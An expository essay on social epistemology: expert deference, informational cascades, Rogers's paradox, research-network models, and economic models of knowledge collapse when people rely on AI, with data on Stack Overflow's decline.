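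Gregory Lewis, a British doctor, argued in *In Defence of Epistemic Modesty* that people should nearly always defer to the weight of informed opinion. If two friends who are equally good at arithmetic get different totals for a restaurant bill, neither should favour a total just because it is their own. Lewis applies the same reasoning to an outsider who disagrees with thousands of better-informed people, even if the outsider's arguments seem stronger. He distinguishes how a question looks to someone from what they should believe after taking everyone else's views into account. A scientist can therefore spend years on an unpopular idea while accepting that it is probably wrong.

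Much of their disagreement is about how often experts are wrong. Suppose an outsider objects to half of the experts' wrong views and 10% of their right ones. The table shows the results for 1,000 expert views in two fields.

| | Experts wrong 5% of the time | Experts wrong 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Correct objections | 25 | 150 |
| Mistaken objections | 95 | 70 |
| Share of objections that are correct | 21% | 68% |

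Yudkowsky thinks a careful outsider can often tell which sort of field they are facing. Lewis doubts it, and this is the most serious problem for Yudkowsky's approach, because people who wrongly reject vaccines also think they have found a broken field. Lewis is unimpressed by the two successes, because the argument about Japan came from a recognised authority and the lighting experiment involved one person.

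Lewis's rule doesn't settle whose opinion counts as informed. In early 2020, specialists in hospital infection would have told an outsider mostly about the spread of COVID-19 by droplets, while aerosol scientists would have focused mostly on airborne spread. Choosing between them required some understanding of how particles move, but deference was supposed to spare outsiders that sort of judgement. Formal models of premature agreement show that deference can also leave a group with too little independent evidence.

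Sometimes an outsider can act without deciding who is right. Opening a window in 2020 had almost no downside and would have helped if the aerosol scientists were right. Refusing a vaccine because its critics might be right is much riskier.

### Having no filter

Bad gatekeeping can be better than none. Arbuzov and colleagues' model of ICLR 2027 allows a rough comparison of the two, with the conference accepting 32% of papers in both cases.

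| | Reviewers choose | Random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted papers that are among the best 32% | 58.5% | 32% |
| Accepted papers from the worse half | 22% | 50% |
| Papers in the best tenth that miss out | 25% | 68% |

Someone who reads ten accepted papers can expect about six from the best third, instead of about three. That help is worth having when there are 40,458 papers to choose from. But Arbuzov and colleagues define quality as whatever different reviewers see in common, so a prejudice that all reviewers shared would count as quality.

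A rejected paper can also find readers elsewhere. Cortes and Lawrence found that at least 427 of the 1,264 papers NeurIPS rejected in 2014 later appeared in other publications. The harm from approving an unsafe drug is harder to undo. In 1960 and 1961 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, held up approval of the sedative thalidomide because she wanted better evidence that it was safe. In countries where pregnant women could easily get it, thousands of children were born with severe defects.

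The same agency has also been too slow. Yudkowsky's book describes babies who had to be fed through a vein. The standard American formula used soybean oil, which could damage their livers, while European hospitals had an alternative made from fish oil. The agency did not approve that alternative until 2018. The harm from such delays is harder to see than the harm from a drug approved too early, because families may never hear of the drug that would have helped.

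Beygelzimer and colleagues mention the option of checking only whether a research paper is technically sound and leaving readers to judge its importance. Reviewers would no longer have to assess importance, on which they often disagree, but readers would have far more papers to sort through. Some organisers limit submissions instead. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) notes that ACL Rolling Review, which handles papers on language technology, has allowed at most 20 per author since October 2026.

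Arbuzov and colleagues propose that authors rank short summaries of one another's papers, with about twenty people judging each paper, and that only the leading papers get full reviews. They estimate that this would take about 87 working years for ICLR 2027, instead of 188. They have tested the proposal only in simulations. Averaging twenty opinions should remove much of the luck, but if the authors all prefer fashionable topics, twenty of them will favour those topics even more reliably than three reviewers do now.

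## Why can what is best for each person be worse for knowledge as a whole?

A researcher who picks a fashionable topic may get more papers accepted. But if every researcher does this, nobody finds out whether the unfashionable topics were better. No researcher gains by switching alone, so the group is stuck at a local optimum, as the patients' forum was when its members all stopped writing up their cases.

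Economists, anthropologists and philosophers have built simple mathematical models of this problem. The models show exactly which assumptions are enough to produce it, and therefore what might prevent it. They can't show how often it occurs in real science or medicine.

### Copying choices without seeing the reasons

Suppose two clinics treat recurring throat infections and one is better. Patients choose in turn, and each can see which clinic earlier patients chose, but not why. Each also has one private piece of evidence, such as a cousin's experience, that points to the better clinic 70% of the time. They all want the better clinic, and none cares about fitting in.

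The first patient follows her own evidence. If the second patient's evidence points the other way, the two pieces cancel out, and we can assume that he follows his own. Now suppose both choose the north clinic, and the third patient's evidence favours the south one. She can work out that two pieces of evidence favour north and one favours south, which makes north 70% likely to be better. She chooses north, as she would have whichever clinic her own evidence favoured. The fourth patient therefore learns nothing from her choice and faces the same decision she did, so everyone from then on chooses north too.

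Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, gave the name "informational cascade" to the pattern in which each person does best to follow the people ahead and ignore their own evidence.

The first two patients are both right with probability 0.7² = 0.49 and both wrong with probability 0.3² = 0.09. Otherwise they disagree, their choices cancel out and the next two patients start afresh. The chance that everyone ends up copying a wrong choice is therefore

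0.09 / (0.49 + 0.09) = 15.5%

Bikhchandani and colleagues assumed that people toss a coin when the evidence is balanced. That assumption raises the figure to about 25%, because others can then infer less about a person's evidence from their choice.

If 101 patients chose without looking at one another, their majority would be wrong about once in 77,000 times. Even a few independent choices at the start help a great deal. The table shows this for the case where all later patients copy the early majority.

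| Patients who choose without looking | Chance that later patients copy a wrong choice |
|---|---|
| None | 15.5% |
| 11 | 7.8% |
| 21 | 2.6% |
| 101 | 0.001% |

But nobody wants to be one of the 21, because each of them is right 70% of the time, and most would have been right more than 80% of the time if they had looked. The philosopher Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, compares this to a public goods problem, in which each person does what is best for themselves and the group ends up worse off.

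A cascade rests on much less evidence than it appears to. If the first two patients choose north and a thousand more follow, their choices still reflect only two patients' worth of evidence. Suppose a newspaper then publishes a survey that favours the south clinic and is about as reliable as one patient's evidence. The next patient whose own evidence also favours south now has two pieces of evidence on each side, so she follows her own and the cascade ends. Bikhchandani and colleagues used this fragility to explain why fashions can change suddenly.

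Laboratory experiments largely confirm that groups waste information in this way, according to Zollman's review, though individuals follow the theory less closely. Some people act on their own evidence when they would do better to copy others, which helps those who choose after them. In one experiment, people bought private evidence more often than it was worth. But people also treat late choices in a cascade as fresh evidence, which makes the cascade harder to stop. Stronger evidence didn't always break a cascade when it should have.

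The trap depends on people seeing others' choices without the reasons for them. If each patient could read what earlier patients had heard, evidence would keep accumulating and later patients would eventually correct a bad start. Zollman also notes that a group will eventually reach the truth if there is always some chance that someone has evidence strong enough to outweigh any crowd.

Experts risk a cascade whenever they see one another's verdicts. Bikhchandani and colleagues give the example of a referee who learns that two other journals have rejected the paper she is reviewing. She has good reason to mark it down, and so does the next referee. Only rejections can cascade in this way, because the first acceptance ends the process.

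### Copying until it no longer pays

In the clinic example, the better clinic stays better. In *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, the anthropologist Rogers (1988) studied copying in a world that changes. He imagined an animal, the snerdwump, that can either learn about its surroundings directly, at some loss to itself, or copy a snerdwump from the previous generation.

Suppose that in each round a right answer scores 1 point and a wrong one loses 1 point. Learning always gives the right answer but uses up 0.2 points, so a learner ends up with 0.8. Copying uses up no points, but the answer may be out of date. Each round, the world has a 10% chance of changing, after which an old answer is as likely to be wrong as right, so it scores 0 on average.

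Let p be the share of people who copy and S the average value of a copied answer. A copier picks someone at random from the previous round. With probability 1 − p that person was a learner, whose answer was worth 1 at the time. With probability p that person was also a copier, whose answer was worth S. Either way, the answer has a 90% chance of having survived:

S = 0.9 × [(1 − p) + p × S]

Solving for S gives

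S = 0.9(1 − p) / (1 − 0.9p)

When hardly anyone copies, S is close to 0.9. That beats the learner's 0.80, so people switch to copying. As they switch, more of the copied answers are themselves copies of copies, and S falls. People stop switching when S = 0.80:

0.9 − 0.9p = 0.8 − 0.72p, so p = 0.1 / 0.18 = 0.556

About 56% of people now copy. Learners and copiers both get 0.80, the same as everyone got before anybody copied. Other researchers call this Rogers's paradox.

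A different mix would have given a higher average payoff. The average is 0.8(1 − p) + pS, and setting its derivative to zero gives (1 − 0.9p)² = 0.5, or p = 0.325.

| Share who copy | Learner gets | Copier gets | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| One third | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| 56% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Everyone | – | 0 | 0 |

The group can't stay at one third copiers, because each learner would gain about 0.06 by switching to copying. Each switch also makes everyone else's copied answers a little more out of date, a loss the switcher doesn't bear. This is a learning externality, and a small transfer would correct it. If each copier paid 0.04 and each learner received 0.02, everyone would get 0.82 and nobody would want to switch.

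In the model, an invention that makes copying easier can leave the average payoff unchanged. If copying wastes 5% of an answer's value, 41% of people copy and the average payoff is 0.80. If an invention removes that waste, 56% copy and the average is still 0.80. Making learning easier does raise the average. If learning takes 0.15 off a person's payoff instead of 0.2, the average rises to 0.85 and only 37% copy. *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (2025) applies the same reasoning to people who learn from AI systems.

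*Model 18*, a tutorial on simulating cultural evolution, includes a way of learning that escapes the paradox. It is called critical social learning, and Magnus Enquist and two colleagues proposed it in 2007. People copy first and learn for themselves only if the copied answer turns out to be wrong. If everyone did this in the example above, 95% of copied answers would still be right, so people would have to learn for themselves only 5% of the time. The average payoff would be 0.99.

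That figure assumes that checking an answer takes no effort. This is nearly true for someone who has copied a method of unblocking a sink, but not for someone who has copied an opinion about vaccine safety. For people who can't check at all, the figure is again Rogers's 0.80.

Rogers left open the possibility that culture benefits people, but wrote that the reason must then be something his model leaves out. An obvious candidate is that people improve on what they copy. In the model, a snerdwump can learn everything there is to know in one round, but a medical student who refused to copy others would never rediscover antibiotics.

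### Sharing results too well

Researchers can also stop learning when nobody copies anyone and they all share their evidence honestly. *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman, 2007) gives an example with four medical researchers. They know how well an old treatment works, but they can find out whether a new one is better or worse only by using it. Each researcher uses whichever treatment she thinks is better.

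Two of the four, C and D, start out thinking the new treatment is probably better, so they try it. It is in fact better, but both have bad luck and get slightly discouraging results, which everyone hears. Each result is one and a half times as likely if the new treatment is worse than if it is better, so each multiplies the odds that the treatment is better by two-thirds.

| Researcher | Chance that the new treatment is better, before | After both results |
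|---|---|---|
| A | 33% | 18% |
| B | 49% | 30% |
| C | 51% | 32% |
| D | 66% | 46% |

All four now prefer the old treatment. Using it gives them no evidence about the new one, so they never discover their mistake. With these numbers, they abandon a better treatment this way 16% of the time. If D hadn't heard about C's result, she would still have put the new treatment's chances at 56% and tried it again.

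Zollman then simulated small groups of researchers who repeated this process many times. In some groups everyone heard everyone's results, while in others the researchers formed a ring and each heard only from the two beside her. The rings settled on the better treatment more often, but took much longer. In later reruns with ten researchers, the ring succeeded about 97% of the time and the fully connected group about 89%.

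*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran Zollman's model over a much wider range of conditions and found that sharing less helps scientists only where learning is very difficult. Zollman's simulations gave the old treatment a 50% success rate and the new one 50.1%, a difference so small that a conventional trial would need nearly eight million patients to have an 80% chance of detecting it. With ten researchers who each treat 1,000 patients a round, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points once the new treatment's success rate reached 51%, and vanished by 52.5%.

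Larger communities also had little to gain from sharing less. With 100 researchers and the original 50.1%, the ring succeeded in every run and the fully connected group in 99.12% of runs, but the ring needed 1,977 rounds on average and the connected group needed 20.

The loss is also small in many of the cases where the effect is strongest. A community that settles on a treatment with a 50% success rate and misses one with a 50.1% success rate loses one cure per thousand patients. The effect matters more when the treatments differ more but data arrive in small batches, as they might for a rare disease. Rosenstock and colleagues found that smaller batches made the ring's advantage larger.

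They point out that withholding data from people is a strange way to deal with a shortage of data. Researchers could instead keep testing a treatment that looks slightly worse, or demand more data before they drop it. In a related model by Zollman and Erich Kummerfeld, researchers sometimes try the option they think is worse. If they do this often enough, the fully connected group does better than the ring.

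In a 2010 follow-up, Zollman used the history of stomach ulcers as an example. Some doctors had suspected that bacteria caused ulcers. In 1954 the American physician Eddy Palmer examined stomach samples from more than a thousand patients and found no bacteria. His method couldn't show them properly, but most researchers dropped the idea. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s and later won a Nobel prize for it.

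Doctors who had never heard of Palmer's study might well have found the answer sooner. But the example fits the model only loosely. Antibiotics turned out to cure most such ulcers, a far larger gain than the model's one in a thousand. And people were misled by a large study with a flawed method, whereas in the model misleading results come only from bad luck. A second team using a different method would have helped more than keeping doctors from reading Palmer's study.

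### Searching a landscape with several peaks

Researchers usually have more than two options. Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, pictured research as a landscape like the one the walker in the fog explored. Each place is an approach to a problem, and its height represents how much scientists can learn from it. Some simulated scientists ignored what others had done, while followers favored approaches that someone had already tried and mavericks avoided them.

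Groups of followers did worse than scientists who worked alone, and groups of mavericks did much better. Adding mavericks to a group of followers also made the followers more productive. Weisberg and Muldoon therefore recommended a mixture of the two for many fields.

Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson argued in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor* that seeking novelty need not be the best strategy, and that Weisberg and Muldoon's conclusion about dividing the work resulted from errors. In *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, Thoma (2015) observed that Weisberg and Muldoon's model implied that every scientist should be a maverick. She blamed implausible assumptions and built another model in which a mixture of approaches does help, though under a restriction. The general idea that some scientists should explore while others follow up survives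 this criticism, but the original simulations are poor evidence for it.

In *Better than Best*, Wu (2023) compared two ways of copying. Her simulated scientists searched among more than a million possible approaches, each made up of 20 yes-or-no choices about matters such as methods and instruments. In one community of 100, scientists regularly copied the best approach among their contacts. In the other, they copied a randomly chosen contact whose approach was better than their own. Between rounds of copying, everyone tried small changes.

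Suppose three researchers are at the places with heights 5, 4 and 1 on a path with heights 2, 5, 3, 1, 4, 9 and 6. If everyone copies the best, all three end up at 5, where no small step leads up, and nobody finds the 9. If everyone instead copies someone better, the researcher at 4 still moves to 5, her only better option. But the researcher at 1 chooses at random between 5 and 4. Half the time he picks 4, and his next step takes him to the 9, where the others can follow.

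Picking at random gives him 4.5 on average, while copying the best would have given him 5 straight away. In Wu's simulations, the communities that copied the best were ahead at first, but those that copied someone better usually overtook them. The advantage was largest where scientists had many contacts. It was less reliable when they copied in every round, which left no time to explore. On the path above, the researcher at 4 would have reached the 9 by herself if she had waited one round before copying anybody.

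When Wu put scientists who copied the best results in the same community as scientists who explored, the copiers did well early on and later benefited by free-riding on what the explorers found. A scientist who understood this would want her colleagues to explore while she copied their best results, so Wu suggests paying for exploratory work or attracting people who enjoy it for its own sake.

Problem solvers with different methods can help a group for a similar reason, as in Hong and Page's simulations. But experiments with people give less consistent results than the models. Zollman's review cites several in which groups searched better when each member saw less of what the others were doing. In 2012 Winter Mason and Duncan Watts ran a similar experiment in which the better-connected groups did best, even though Mason and Watts had designed the problem to favour the less-connected ones.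 People may keep exploring more than the models assume.

### Deferring to experts and abandoning them

A patient who takes her doctor's advice doesn't harm medical knowledge, because she wouldn't have run a clinical trial anyway. In Rogers's terms, she copies someone who either learned directly or copied someone who did. Public money for research helps by paying some people to learn even though they could copy, much like the small transfer that kept the best mix stable.

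The danger is greater when the people paid to learn also copy. The health officials who took the droplet theory from their textbooks were repeating a claim that the textbooks had also copied, and that dated from 1910. Each of them was behaving sensibly. A young scientist who spends five years testing what everyone believes will usually confirm it and get little credit.

Abandoning experts doesn't solve this. In Rogers's model, a population in which nobody copies also gets 0.80, and real people would do far worse if each had to work out medicine, law and engineering alone. People who stop listening to experts mostly start copying someone else. A man who refuses a vaccine because of a popular video, and whose friends refuse because he did, has joined another cascade, which may well contain less evidence than the one he left.

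Rejecting the experts' view helps others only if the person tries something different and reports the result, even if it fails. Yudkowsky's experiment with bright lights was this kind of exploration, but a patients' forum can add much more evidence. Forty members are learners if each describes what they tried and how it went, whatever they think of doctors, but they are copiers if they all repeat the same article.

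### Reporting an impression separately

Cascades have a simple remedy in principle. People can act on everything they know, including other people's opinions, but tell others what they would have thought without those opinions. *Independent impression*, a reference page on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the opinion they share an independent impression and contrasts it with an all-things-considered belief. It traces the idea to a blog comment by Rolf Nelson, who complained that there was no accepted term for a person's opinion before factoring in everyone else's.

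Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* explains the danger of confusing a person's own impression with the view they reach after adjusting for other people's opinions. Suppose Adam thinks a claim is 80% likely to be true, while Beatrice and Charlie each arrive at 40% alone. The average is 53%. But if Beatrice hears from Adam first, moves to the midpoint and announces 60%, the average of the three stated views becomes (80 + 60 + 40) / 3 = 60%, because Adam's opinion counts one and a half times. Lewis advises people to publish their impressions and keep their adjusted views mostly for their own decisions.

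The third patient at the clinics could choose north and still tell the next patient that her cousin preferred south. If later patients also passed on what they had heard, the hundredth could almost certainly tell from the reports which clinic was better. This removes the conflict between the individual and the group, since nobody has to make a worse choice for the others' benefit.

Reporting your own impression separately from the belief you act on is harder in practice than in a model. After years in a field, few people can say what they would think if they had never heard their colleagues' views. Two people's impressions are also not independent if both come from the same textbook. And someone who says "I think it's 40%, but I'm acting as if it were 60%" may sound confused or insincere to anyone who doesn't know the custom.

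Separate reports would not have helped Zollman's researchers either. The researchers already shared all their evidence but needed more, which they could get only through further use of the new treatment. Rogers's copiers have no impressions of their own to report. Separate reports keep a group from wasting the evidence it has, but someone still has to gather more.

### Why an unlikely idea can be worth testing

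A person who disagrees with most experts is probably wrong, but if right, may add far more to knowledge than one more person who agrees with them. Suppose 20 teams are working on the leading explanation of a disease, which has a 50% chance of being correct. If an explanation is correct, each team that works on it has a 20% chance of finding a cure. A rival explanation has only a 5% chance of being correct, and nobody is studying it. Which explanation should one more team study?

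If the extra team works on the leading explanation, it makes a difference only if the explanation is correct, the other 20 teams all fail and the new one succeeds. The probability of this is 0.5 × 0.8²⁰ × 0.2, or about 0.12%. If it works on the rival, the probability is 0.05 × 0.2, or 1%. The extra team is therefore almost nine times as likely to make a difference by working on the rival, even though the rival is only a tenth as likely to be true.

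This argument holds only if the rival explanation is likely enough to be correct and has been neglected. If it had less than about a 0.6% chance of being correct, the team should join the other 20, so the argument doesn't justify funding every fringe theory. Once several teams have tried the rival without success, another attempt would contribute less.

In *Deference Culture in EA*, Joey (2022) makes a similar case about effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He argues that unconventional projects can be very valuable even though they fail more often, and that people should defer less as they learn more about a subject. Stefan Schubert replied that most people still give their own beliefs too much weight. The experiments in which people overpaid for private evidence give his reply some support.

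Another commenter, Emrik, suggested that how much a person should defer depends on their role. Someone who allocates money should defer whenever others probably know better, because the result depends on being right. An explorer should try not to end up with the same beliefs as everyone else, because it doesn't matter which explorer finds the answer as long as somebody does. Zollman's D had to fill both roles, because she could test the new treatment only by preferring it for her own patients. A clinical trial separates the two roles, because a doctor who thinks a new treatment has a 46% chance of being better can give the standard one to most of her patients and still enrol some, with their consent, in a trial that assigns treatments at random.

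## If people stop learning what AI can tell them, who produces new knowledge?

A doctor who works out why a patient's throat infections keep coming back is mainly trying to help that patient, but she may also learn something about the bacteria and pass it on to colleagues. If an AI system gives her the answer instead, the patient may do just as well, but the colleagues learn nothing. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a mathematical model of what could happen if a whole society relied on AI in this way.

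### Why effort has two products

In the model, a good decision needs two kinds of knowledge. General knowledge is the same for everybody, such as which bacteria are going round and which drugs kill them. Personal knowledge concerns one case, such as a patient's symptoms and allergies. In the simplest version, a decision succeeds only if the person is right about both, so the probability of success is P × Q, where P is the chance of being right about the general question and Q is the chance of being right about the personal one.

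A person's effort raises Q and adds a little to the general knowledge that everyone later shares. Nobody considers this second effect, a learning externality, when deciding how hard to work. AI advice also raises Q but adds nothing to general knowledge.

The table shows how much a person gains from making the effort in three situations, using invented numbers.

| | P | Q without effort | Q with effort | Gain in P × Q |
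|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 90% | 50% | 80% | 27 points |
| Good AI advice | 90% | 75% | 85% | 9 points |
| Good AI advice, after general knowledge has declined | 50% | 75% | 85% | 5 points |

Good advice makes effort less worthwhile, and so does a decline in general knowledge. Without AI, people who made the effort succeeded 72% of the time. Someone who relies on the AI alone succeeds 68% of the time at first, so skipping the effort seems worth the small drop. After general knowledge has declined, however, the same person succeeds only 38% of the time.

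General knowledge declines because the world keeps changing. Acemoglu and colleagues measure it by its precision, X, which is one divided by the variance of the shared estimate. From one generation to the next,

1/X′ = 1/(X + N) + d

where N is what people's effort adds and d is how much the world changes. If X = 4, N = 1 and d = 0.05, then 1/X′ = 1/5 + 1/20 = 1/4, so precision stays at 4. At that level, people are right about the general question 95% of the time. If N halves for good, precision settles at about 2.9 and they are right 91% of the time. If nobody learns anything new for 20 generations, they are right 63% of the time, and precision keeps falling towards zero.

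### When the decline feeds on itself

If people halved their effort to learn and kept it there, the damage would be limited. But effort may keep falling, because people have even less reason to learn as general knowledge declines. Whether this spiral stops depends on how sharply people cut their effort when the reward falls, which economists call the elasticity of effort. With an elasticity of 1, halving the reward for a little more effort halves the effort people make. With an elasticity of 4, the same change cuts effort to a sixteenth.

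The critical value of the elasticity, ε, is four. When X is small, the chance of being right about the general question is proportional to √X, and so is the reward for effort. Effort is therefore proportional to X^(ε/2), while the effort needed to keep X from falling is proportional to X².

When a small stock of knowledge halves, the effort needed to maintain it falls to a quarter. If ε is 2, people's actual effort only halves, which is more than enough, so the stock recovers. If ε is 6, their effort falls to an eighth, which is too little, so the stock keeps shrinking.

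With an elasticity above 4, a society can have a tipping point: it keeps most of its general knowledge if it starts with enough, but otherwise eventually loses all of it. Acemoglu and colleagues call this loss knowledge collapse. More accurate AI raises the tipping point, and beyond a certain accuracy no starting stock is large enough to prevent collapse. With an elasticity below 4 there is no tipping point, but more accurate AI still reduces general knowledge. In both cases, welfare (what people gain from their decisions, minus the cost of their effort) may rise with AI accuracy at first but eventually falls.

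### Making AI advice worse on purpose

Acemoglu and colleagues propose limiting the accuracy of personal AI advice in two phases. A regulator would first suspend the advice completely, so that people learn for themselves until general knowledge is safely above the tipping point. It would then allow the advice again, with a permanent cap on its accuracy. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a plain-language summary, describes the two-phase policy as generally necessary, but in the model the suspension is unnecessary if general knowledge is already high enough.

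The cap would be hard to set. With an elasticity of 5, the best level of accuracy in a very large, well-connected community is about 83% of the level that causes collapse, so a cap set a fifth too high would reach that level. Patients would also have to accept deliberately worse advice today for the sake of other people's knowledge later. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, call the proposal politically infeasible and would rather improve how people share verified knowledge.

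Better sharing, for example through good public forums and open databases, always raises welfare in the model because each person's effort then helps more people. But sharing alone offers little protection against rapidly improving AI. In a very large community, doubling the AI accuracy that people can safely use requires squaring the number of people who share knowledge.

### What the model leaves out

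Everyone in the model lives for one period and has the same motives. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that this leaves out long-lived experts who spend their later years teaching and correcting others. She compares them to grandmothers, whose help with raising children may explain why humans live so long. A senior surgeon who trains junior ones isn't doing it to make better decisions about her own patients, so AI advice gives her little reason to stop.

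Robbins is right that such people would prevent a complete collapse. Acemoglu and colleagues show in an extension that any steady supply of general knowledge does this. But much could still be lost. In the example above, if teachers add 0.1 in each generation and everyone else adds nothing, people end up right about the general question 76% of the time, down from 95%. Senior surgeons also start as trainees, so their future number depends on how many young people learn surgery now.

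People also learn out of curiosity or because their profession requires it, and some are paid to discover things. The model does not include researchers, who produce much of medical knowledge in laboratories and clinical trials. It fits programming better, where people have produced a great deal of shared knowledge while fixing their own code.

Kallel and El Louadi point out that nobody has measured the elasticity that collapse depends on. A value above 4 seems high because working hours usually respond much less than that to pay, although people may give up learning more easily than work. Kallel and El Louadi also argue that people may use the time AI saves them to solve harder problems and share what they find. These objections make a sudden collapse less likely, but the model predicts a gradual decline at any elasticity.

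A more basic assumption is that AI gives only personal advice. A chatbot that recommends an antibiotic is also using general knowledge about bacteria, and its user can benefit without having that knowledge. In another extension, Acemoglu and colleagues let AI improve the sharing of general knowledge too. General knowledge still vanishes as the advice becomes extremely accurate, but only if sharing doesn't improve too fast relative to the advice.

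### One AI system for every subject

People increasingly take questions on every subject to the same few chatbots. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, compare this with having a separate system for each subject. In their model, people keep adjusting their beliefs towards those of the people they listen to and towards an AI system's answer. The AI system learns from people's beliefs in turn:

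new AI answer = ρ × old AI answer + (1 − ρ) × weighted average of people's beliefs

The weights are how much the system learns from each group. A low ρ means that it updates quickly.

Suppose nurses know about throats and plumbers know about drains. The truth about each subject is 1, and people who know nothing about a subject start with a belief of 0. Two specialised systems, each learning only from the people who know its subject, start by answering 1. A general system that gives nurses 70% of the weight on every subject starts by answering 0.7 about throats and 0.3 about drains. Giving plumbers more weight would improve its answers about drains and worsen those about throats.

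Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues prove that specialised AI systems make people's final beliefs more accurate on every subject than having no AI, and that replacing them with one general system makes those beliefs less accurate on at least one subject. Both results assume that people who know a subject rely on its specialised system more than others do. The second result also assumes that the general system uses the same weights for every subject. A real chatbot can learn to rely on medical writing for medical questions, so the proof doesn't show that every general-purpose system is worse.

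Fast updating causes a different problem, because the system learns from beliefs it has just influenced. Suppose a majority and a minority each talk mostly among themselves. If the system updates fast enough, almost no choice of weights improves beliefs for every degree of separation between the groups and every pattern of AI use the model allows. This is a strict test, and a system that fails it can still make people better informed in a particular society.

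### When models learn from earlier models

Chatbots can also learn directly from text that earlier models wrote. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) tested this first with simple models that predict each word from the two before it. Le trained one on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, then trained each new model on text from the previous one. The table shows how many of the book's rare words were left after twelve rounds.

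| Human-written share of each round's text | Rare words left |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| 10% | 49% |
| 30% | 75% |
| 50% | 86% |

Rare words disappear first because of chance. If a word is expected to appear about once in the next sample, there is a 37% chance that it won't appear at all, and a model that learns only from that sample can't use it. A word expected to appear ten times is almost certain to appear. Keeping all the earlier text prevented the loss completely.

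Old text doesn't help when facts change. Le invented 2,000 people, each living in one of 50 cities, and trained a small 2022 language model on sentences about where they lived. Training ran for ten rounds, and some people moved between rounds. In each round, 30% of the text gave people's current cities and the previous model wrote the rest. The table averages results from the last five rounds for models that built on what the previous model had learned.

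| People who moved between rounds | Correct answers | Outdated answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 0% |
| 5% | 55% | 5% |
| 20% | 40% | 14% |
| 40% | 28% | 21% |

Models that saw only current addresses got about 53% right no matter how many people moved. Building on earlier models therefore helped when nobody moved and hurt when many people did. These percentages are weak evidence about today's chatbots, which are far larger and can look things up. But they can look up a current fact only if somebody has recorded it.

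Le then asks who would do that, using a theoretical model in which people can put effort into finding out a fact for themselves or ask an AI system with no effort. What they write trains the next system. As in Rogers's paradox, people switch to asking until nobody is better off than before the AI system existed. If the effort of finding out equals 30% of the value of a right answer, the system ends up right 70% of the time. If 5% of facts also change in each round, about 12% of the text must come from people who found things out for themselves.

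The outcome is better if people differ in how hard they find learning, because those who find it hardest gain from asking. Easy checking also helps. If checking an answer uses up 5% of the value of a right answer, and people look further only when the answer is wrong, the average payoff rises from 70% to 93% of that value. Le hasn't tested this part with real users or trained models.

*Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin, 2026) shows how such feedback can leave everyone worse off. In its model, two people share the benefit of joint work, and AI gets worse as more people use it. In one example, doing a share of the work by hand lowers a person's payoff by 2, while using AI lowers it by 1.5. People switch to AI until its declining quality takes another 0.5 from each user's payoff, which cancels the advantage. The user's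 partner also loses 0.5 because of the lower quality, so average welfare falls from 2.5 to 2.25.

Baumann and colleagues' theorem covers work that people would do without AI, in cases where heavy use makes AI much worse and some people go back to working by hand. AI raises welfare in their model when the work is something nobody would otherwise do. They also assume that AI work is never better than human work, which is already false for some medical diagnoses.

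### The fall of Stack Overflow

So far these are predictions, and nobody has measured a society's stock of general knowledge. The clearest related data come from Stack Overflow, a public website where programmers ask and answer questions. KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026) gives the number of new questions in selected months, excluding deleted questions.

| Month | New questions |
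|---|---|
| March 2014 (the peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (ChatGPT's release) | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

The decline began around 2014, before ChatGPT's release, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead*. But if questions had kept falling at their average rate between the peak and ChatGPT's release, there would still have been about 82,000 in September 2026. In 2024, Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues made a more careful comparison, using similar websites, including some whose users had little access to ChatGPT. They estimated that ChatGPT had reduced activity on Stack Overflow by about 25% within six months.

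When people stop asking a question online, it matters less if hundreds of others have already asked it. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, used AI to rate the difficulty of 54,600 questions about the programming language Python. The share of basic questions fell from about 33% before ChatGPT to about 7% three years later, while the share of advanced questions rose from 15% to 54%.

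If the percentages Han and colleagues report apply to the whole site, the number of advanced questions fell from about 16,000 in November 2022 to about 2,200 in December 2025. Hard questions declined more slowly than easy ones, but most of them disappeared too, so the percentages don't support the paper's conclusion that complex knowledge persists while easy knowledge disappears. Some of the people best able to answer hard questions are also leaving. The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026) reports that Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland followed 24,304 contributors for 17 months and found that those with the highest reputations were disproportionately likely to leave.

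A Stack Overflow executive, quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), replied that the knowledge hasn't disappeared and that people now reach it in a different way. The millions of old answers do still exist, but they don't help much with software that came out last month. Kallel and El Louadi raise a stronger possibility, that programmers still work through new problems but in private chats and company documents. Counting public questions can't show whether this is happening, though it does show that outsiders can read less of what programmers work out.

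### Reddit and Wikipedia

Other communities haven't seen the same decline. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) compared 26 Reddit advice communities, including one where people put medical questions to doctors, with 90 hobby communities, such as one for knitting. It covered the six months after ChatGPT's release and the same months a year earlier. Posts in the advice communities rose by an estimated 5.1% relative to the hobby ones, and the data ruled out a fall of more than 3.4%.

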